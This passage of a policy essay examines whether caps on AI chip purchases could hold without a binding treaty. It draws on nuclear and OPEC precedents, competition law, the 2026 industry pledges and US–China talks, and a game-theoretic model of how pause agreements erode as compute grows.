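Chinese output was still small, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). It cites an estimate that Huawei and other Chinese companies had production capacity equal to 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and would have only 2.2% in 2027. Chinese capacity would still grow by about 25% over those two years if Nvidia's tripled, but would shrink by about 17% if Nvidia's only doubled.

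According to the headline of James's August report, Chinese-made chips had cornered the Chinese market. That could be true even if Chinese factories make few chips by world standards, because Nvidia was selling so little in China. Market share is therefore weak evidence of whether the limits have increased Chinese output.

Producing enough chips seems to be a bigger obstacle for China than the design of its best chip. *How Much Progress* describes the H200 as only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, although DeepSeek's trouble training on Ascend chips suggests that comparing specifications misses some of the difference. Memory is another bottleneck. Chinese companies were making an older generation of high-bandwidth memory, HBM2, and planned to ship the next generation by 2026.

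None of these figures shows how much of China's output the limits caused, since Beijing's industrial policy and rising demand for AI would have encouraged investment anyway. To measure the effect, researchers would have to estimate how many chips China would have made if its companies could have bought freely from Nvidia.

The effect could still become large if it builds up over time. Suppose a cap keeps 500,000 chips a year from Chinese buyers but leads Chinese factories to make an extra 100,000 chips in the first year, 200,000 in the second, and so on. In the fifth year, the extra production equals the number of chips withheld that year. By the end of the ninth, Chinese buyers have received as many chips in total as they would have without the cap, and from then on they have more. A government that kept the cap for a decade would slow these buyers for years, but it would end up with a larger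 competitor and less control over that competitor's chip supply.

A cap on the main suppliers' output would give independent chipmakers the same opportunity. If all 10 million chips in the first example came from Nvidia, Chinese capacity at 5.3% of Nvidia's would be 530,000 chips. Doubling that capacity would replace about a quarter of the 2 million chips removed by the factory cap. A supplier cap would therefore reduce the total substantially in the short run, while a cap of 3 million on company A would not reduce it at all.

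## Can caps hold without a binding international agreement?

By early December 2026, no group of governments or companies had publicly agreed to cap its members' compute purchases. A group could try this without a treaty, since states have restrained themselves informally before. Those precedents are encouraging where participants gave up something they no longer needed or mainly restricted outsiders, but much less so where each participant gained by exceeding its own limit.

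### National rules in parallel

A government can cap purchases by companies in its own territory without making commitments to other countries. To slow the leading developers, the United States and China would both have to impose caps, and countries where their companies might build instead would need similar rules.

Each government could read the other's laws and compare them with suppliers' sales and satellite images of large sites. Each would have much more trouble learning how many chips a building holds or how often officials grant exceptions. If only one government acts, its companies fall behind, and during a shortage the chips they give up will probably go to rivals.

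A conditional law could reduce that risk. Congress might pass a cap that takes effect only when China adopts a comparable one and lapses if China drops it, so neither country would have to go first. Someone would still have to decide what counts as comparable. A Chinese limit on imported chips, for instance, would leave Chinese-made chips uncapped, and American companies would quickly object.

Washington and Beijing both limited H200 sales in 2026 without a joint agreement, and the stricter limit largely determined deliveries. Each government acted for its own reasons, not in exchange for restraint by the other. Separate national limits can evidently work side by side when each government wants its own limit anyway, but the H200 case provides little evidence about governments that would rather not have one.

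### A group of supplier states

The United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands host the main suppliers. Their governments could limit production together, and could count the chips, memory and machines leaving the factories.

A member that restricted sales would lose business, and the restriction would not reduce supply if another member filled the orders. The incentive to fill them varies along the supply chain. South Korean and American companies both make high-bandwidth memory, so either country's companies could profit if the other's sold less. No other company can quickly replace TSMC's packaging, so Taiwan could limit supply almost alone, but it is unlikely to do so against the wishes of the United States, its main arms supplier.

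The closest precedent is the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven supplier states began meeting in London the next year, and the group published common export guidelines in 1978. It now has 48 members and decides by consensus. The guidelines aren't legally binding, so each member applies them through its own export laws. If one member refuses to export certain dual-use goods, the others have agreed to consult it before selling the same item to the same buyer. Chip suppliers could adopt a similar rule to stop a refused buyer from getting the chips from another country.

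The Nuclear Suppliers Group has had trouble restraining its most powerful members. In 2008 it exempted India from its main export condition after heavy lobbying by the United States, which wanted civilian nuclear trade with India. China built more reactors in Pakistan and argued that a deal it made before joining the group covered them.

A bigger difference is that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls exports, and its members have never used it to limit the reactors they build at home. Many of the largest buyers of AI chips are American, so a supplier group that wanted to slow AI would have to restrict sales within the United States, its most powerful member. The nuclear group could also rely on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which already obliged most buyers to accept inspections.

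### Reciprocal steps

One country could limit its own purchases for a short time and invite its rival to do the same. President George H. W. Bush tried this with nuclear weapons on 27 September 1991. He announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from around the world and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet steps eight days later.

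The United States and the Soviet Union took thousands of weapons out of service without signing a treaty or arranging inspections. Bush could go first because the United States would have lost little even if Gorbachev had done nothing. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, so the American weapons in Europe had lost most of their purpose. Bush also worried about who would control Soviet warheads if the country broke up. American officials later said that Russia had not fully kept its commitments, but without inspections outsiders could not determine whether it had.

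AI chips are becoming more valuable to both sides, so going first would cost more. Suppose each side's compute doubles every six months, and one side stops adding any for d months before returning to its old growth rate. Compared with what it would have had, it is left with:

share remaining = 2^(−d/6)

If one country halts first, a one-month halt leaves it with 11% less compute than it would have had, a three-month halt with 29% less, and a six-month halt with half. A cautious government would therefore start with a month. But a month is too short to see whether the rival has followed, because chips the rival ordered six months earlier may still be arriving. Satellites could show that construction had stopped, but not that deliveries to existing buildings had stopped. To check deliveries, the first country would have to rely on sales records from Nvidia and AMD, which don't cover Chinese-made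 chips.

### Company pledges and the example of OPEC

The largest AI companies could each pledge to stay under a limit as long as named rivals do too. They could follow one another's spending through published accounts, but spending is a poor measure of compute. An independent auditor could check compliance more reliably by collecting each company's orders in confidence and announcing only whether the company was within its limit. A company that kept its pledge while others broke theirs would lose customers, and perhaps investors and staff.

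OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, has the same difficulty with its production quotas. All its members benefit when the group sells less oil and the price rises, but each earns more by selling extra at that price. In *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), the political scientist Jeff Colgan found that between 1982 and 2009 OPEC exceeded its quotas 96% of the time, by about 10% on average.

A cap on compute would still limit purchases after a 10% overshoot if it were set far below what companies wanted to buy. Colgan's more damaging finding is that OPEC membership seemed to have little effect on how much oil countries produced, so most of the quotas barely limited production. He concluded that OPEC worked more as a political club than as a cartel.

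His data end before 2020, when the pandemic sharply reduced demand for oil and OPEC and its partners made record production cuts. But producers could not have sold that oil at a decent price anyway, whereas AI companies would be making their pledges while demand exceeded supply. They would also find it hard to punish a cheat. Saudi Arabia can threaten to flood the oil market, but a developer that responded to a broken pledge by buying more chips would restart the race.

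### What competition law allows

Companies that agree to limit purchases risk prosecution in the United States, even if they have good reasons. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts treat some kinds, including agreements between competitors to restrict output, as illegal without weighing their benefits. The law also applies to buyers. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled against sugar refiners who had fixed the price they paid farmers for beets. If AI companies agreed to buy fewer chips, prosecutors could argue that they were holding down the price of chips, limiting the supply of AI services, or both. A company can be fined up to $100 million, and its executives can go to prison for up to ten years.

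Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work, but the Court refused to consider whether that was true, because Congress had already chosen competition. European law is more flexible and can allow an agreement if its benefits reach consumers and it goes no further than necessary. But in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on exhaust-cleaning technology beyond what the law required.

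Each company may decide by itself to buy less, but making that decision conditional on what its rivals do is legally risky. A chief executive who says "we will stop at 100,000 chips if our rivals do" comes close to proposing a deal, and American regulators have acted against public proposals of this kind. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, of using a call with stock analysts to invite its main rival to collude on prices.

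Companies can cooperate in ways that carry less antitrust risk. They can lobby together for a law that caps all of them, and they can usually agree on how to test models, provided they don't discuss quantities or prices. The Defense Production Act also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. To use it for a purchase cap, the president would have to believe that slower AI development served national defence. Competition law therefore gives companies a reason to seek a cap through the government, which could write the cap itself.

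### The calls and pledges of 2026

AI companies and their employees seem to understand this problem. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) reports that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a day later, thezvi counted 1,224 signatures and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the text.

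The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter called for the means to slow down if necessary, not for a stop or a pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among the companies' leaders that progress may need to slow, but that no lab can risk slowing down alone.

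In a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, without waiting for the federal government. If the framework included purchase limits, the companies would need protection from competition law, and a state legislature can't exempt them from federal statutes just by asking them to cooperate.

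Eight days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone. ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment. These pledges concern inspection rather than quantity, but embedded evaluators could support a cap by checking how many chips a company runs, if the company agreed to include that in their job.

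On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Its main terms, quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, are that companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge. The accord is voluntary and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, does not establish a common auditor or a single way of testing.

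Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Lisa Su of AMD attended the event but didn't sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. A purchase cap that left out their companies would miss two of the largest data-centre operators and Nvidia's main American competitor. The purpose of the event also wasn't to slow AI development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the accord's terms as pressing ahead while the companies police themselves.

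None of these letters, pledges and agreements limits how much compute anyone may buy.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in late September to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the Americans write "super intelligence" and the Chinese write "AI". In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik.

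The clearest result since October concerns weapons. Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. This would limit China's purchases without a matching limit on American ones.

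An incident channel could still help a future cap. If one government saw signs that the other had broken a limit, it could ask for an explanation before exceeding the limit itself. But the two sides currently have no agreed limit, and Trump said the same month that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

### What a treaty would add

A treaty could give inspectors a right of entry and set penalties for breaches, which an informal arrangement can't guarantee. The most detailed draft is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP.

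The coalition would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept in a monitored facility. At their theoretical maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. A Chinese company that rented 758 H100s, the American threshold for remote access, could reach 10^24 in about 15 days. The treaty would therefore be far stricter than any limit now in force.

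Most treaty proposals limit training runs rather than purchases. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found proposed thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. A single H100 could reach the lowest in about 12 days. Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose that national AI safety institutes audit developers above a threshold and pause development if the risk is unacceptable.

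Purchase limits play a supporting role in such plans. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines production quotas and export controls with a register of chips. The paper compares licensing chips before sale to withholding tax from wages, and later inspections to a tax audit. A government that relied only on inspections would have to recover chips after the buyer had used them.

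Controls on new chips also make inspection easier. As Koopmanschap and Barten explain, if every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty begins. That search is the hardest part. Epoch AI couldn't trace 4.5 million frontier chips to a particular company. It attributed 1.12 million of them to China as a whole and the rest to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Satellites would miss a cluster of 16 H100s, which draws less power than many small workshops.

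Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that states may also stockpile chips when they expect a ban. He argues that a state that slows its own AI development risks falling behind, so lasting restraint requires verifying that rivals are slowing too.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspections could expose secrets, that the United States would give up its lead, and that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist. Binding rules don't guarantee compliance either. The Security Council's resolutions on Iraq were binding, but neighbouring countries still let Iraqi oil through.

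### Why an agreement may weaken with time

Even a verified agreement could become harder to keep as computing power grows. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower that agree to pause AI development for 36 months while continuing safety research. He assumes that:

- The follower is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader.
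- Both countries' compute doubles every six months, even during the pause.
- Without a pause, the leader needs 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field.

If the follower secretly resumes development at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. If it waits until month 24, it needs only 5.74 months because it has much more compute by then. The leader has to discover the breach and respond within that time.

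Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and its rival doesn't find out in time. A cheat caught in time also ends up in the race and gets 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught reaches about 32%:

0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 = 2.5

Let w be the months available to catch a cheat, and m the strength of monitoring, measured as the expected number of findings a month while a country is cheating. The chance of a timely finding is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32% when m × w is 0.383, so a shorter window needs stronger monitoring to reach the same chance. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, and Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. Neither will accept an m above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. The shortest window in which the agreement can work is then 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months.

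| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed | Worth paying for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

Cooperation can last until month 18.9. The date changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
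|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Resuming development takes the leader two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies on its own research | Cannot start |

A purchase cap could remove much of this problem, because the window shortens as compute grows. If neither country added compute during the pause, then in month 24 the follower would still need at least 12 months to catch up, and the agreement would not run out for this reason. Gan doesn't model a cap, because he takes compute growth as given, and inspectors would have to catch secret purchases. But his result is a good reason to include a purchase limit in any agreement to pause AI development.

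The months are illustrative. Gan chose the payoffs without data and took the pace and danger of AI development from the AI Futures Project, as in his model of three labs. When he uses that group's risk figures in the game, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a renewed race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than respond to a breach, and the follower would know it. The monitoring removes the incentive to cheat, but it is also weak by ordinary standards, since a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68% of the time.

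### How much time informal limits could buy

Gan's scenario also contains the best argument for acting without an agreement. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. It falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues safety research, and to 27% if both pause for that long. Most of the benefit of the first year therefore doesn't depend on the follower's cooperation. A second year would require it, because the follower would overtake a leader that kept waiting. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the chance to 7%.

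These figures hold only if whichever country finishes first can end the danger from the other's AI, perhaps by intervening to stop it. If it can't, the risk is 94% with the leader's pause and 79% even with the joint 24-month pause. Scher and colleagues also think a lone pause couldn't last as long, because a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, half of Gan's figure. In Gan's estimate, the follower slows down as it runs out of American ideas to copy. If Chinese developers depend mostly on their own research, six months is the better estimate. In either case, a purchase cap would provide less time than a pause, because developers could keep using the chips they already had.

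Barnett argues for starting early because he thinks governments could later reverse a refusal to accept international inspections, but would struggle to undo the spread of chips to many small or hidden sites. Restraint now could therefore keep a treaty possible even if it did little to slow AI.

The case against informal limits is that the reward for breaking them grows as AI becomes more powerful. If a successful breach in Gan's example were worth 4.2 instead of 3.2, with everything else unchanged, the agreement would need a window of 13.6 months, but the follower can catch up in 12, so cooperation could never start. That calculation includes paid monitoring, which an informal limit might not have. When Trump signed the accord, he said "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" and added that there would probably be no second place. A leader who believes that has little reason to honour an unenforceable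 cap once it starts to matter.

A badly timed limit can increase the danger. In one of Gan's simulations, the leading country slows its own developers whenever the monthly risk gets too high, while the follower keeps racing. The chance of catastrophe rises from 80% to 97%, because the leader slows down most near the end, when the most dangerous systems exist and the follower has time to catch up. Spreading the delay evenly over the whole period lowers the chance to 41%.

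These arguments favour informal limits that begin early and last for months rather than years. The leading country would have to be able to tolerate them even if its rival did nothing, as Bush could in 1991. It could use the time to count chips and agree on inspections, because a treaty that began after the chips were dispersed would first require finding them, and nobody yet knows how to find them all.
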